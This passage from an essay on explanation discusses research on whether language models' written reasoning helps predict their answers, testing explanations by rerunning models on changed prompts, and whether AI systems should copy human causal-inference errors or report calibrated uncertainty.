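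An explanation can also help predict a machine's answers by giving information that has little to do with that machine. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had three small language models answer questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Reasoning that a model wrote before answering improved these predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations it wrote afterwards improved them by 3 to 4. But one model's reasoning also helped predict the other models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama and by an average of 18 for the other two models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning about the passage.

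A more direct test would change the factor that an explanation cites and run the machine again. Researchers can't do this with a patient who has died, but they can easily do it with a language model. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that the counterfactual probabilities of a language model's outputs take the same form as the observed ones, as long as only its starting input is known. Researchers can therefore find out what the model might have answered to a different prompt by giving it that prompt. They need more than one run, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers worse, so researchers should check that the request has not changed the behaviour they want to explain.

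### Copying people or computing correctly

Copying human inference, including its errors, makes sense if the machine is meant to predict people. A program that estimates how a jury will assign responsibility should reproduce the jury's habits, including any tendency to blame rule-breakers too much.

For most other jobs, copying people's errors would do harm. A medical system that explained away as little as people do would overestimate the probability of one disease after finding another that explained the symptom.

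A better system would also include possible causes that the designer left out of the network, and calculate their effects accurately. Some human "errors" may come from reasonable doubt about whether the network is complete, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers left no room for unmentioned causes, which would be dangerous in medicine.

The system could then explain the result as people do, by citing one or two causes out of hundreds. This is reasonable because a listener can't use the full list, and models of causal selection predict fairly well which causes people will find informative. The system should also say how sure it is. Gerstenberg gives the example of a prosecutor who shows a jury a video simulating a car accident as if the driver had not been speeding. The jury may find it convincing, although the lawyers could have made a hundred others with different endings. He suggests that an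 expert run many simulations and report, for instance, a 98% chance that the car's speed contributed.

A short explanation in human terms can lead listeners to the wrong counterfactual even when the calculation behind it is right. Developers could check for this by asking listeners what would have happened without the cited cause and comparing their answers with the system's calculation. Hong and Roth found that confidence rose far more than accuracy, which is a good reason not to rely on listeners' sense that they have understood.
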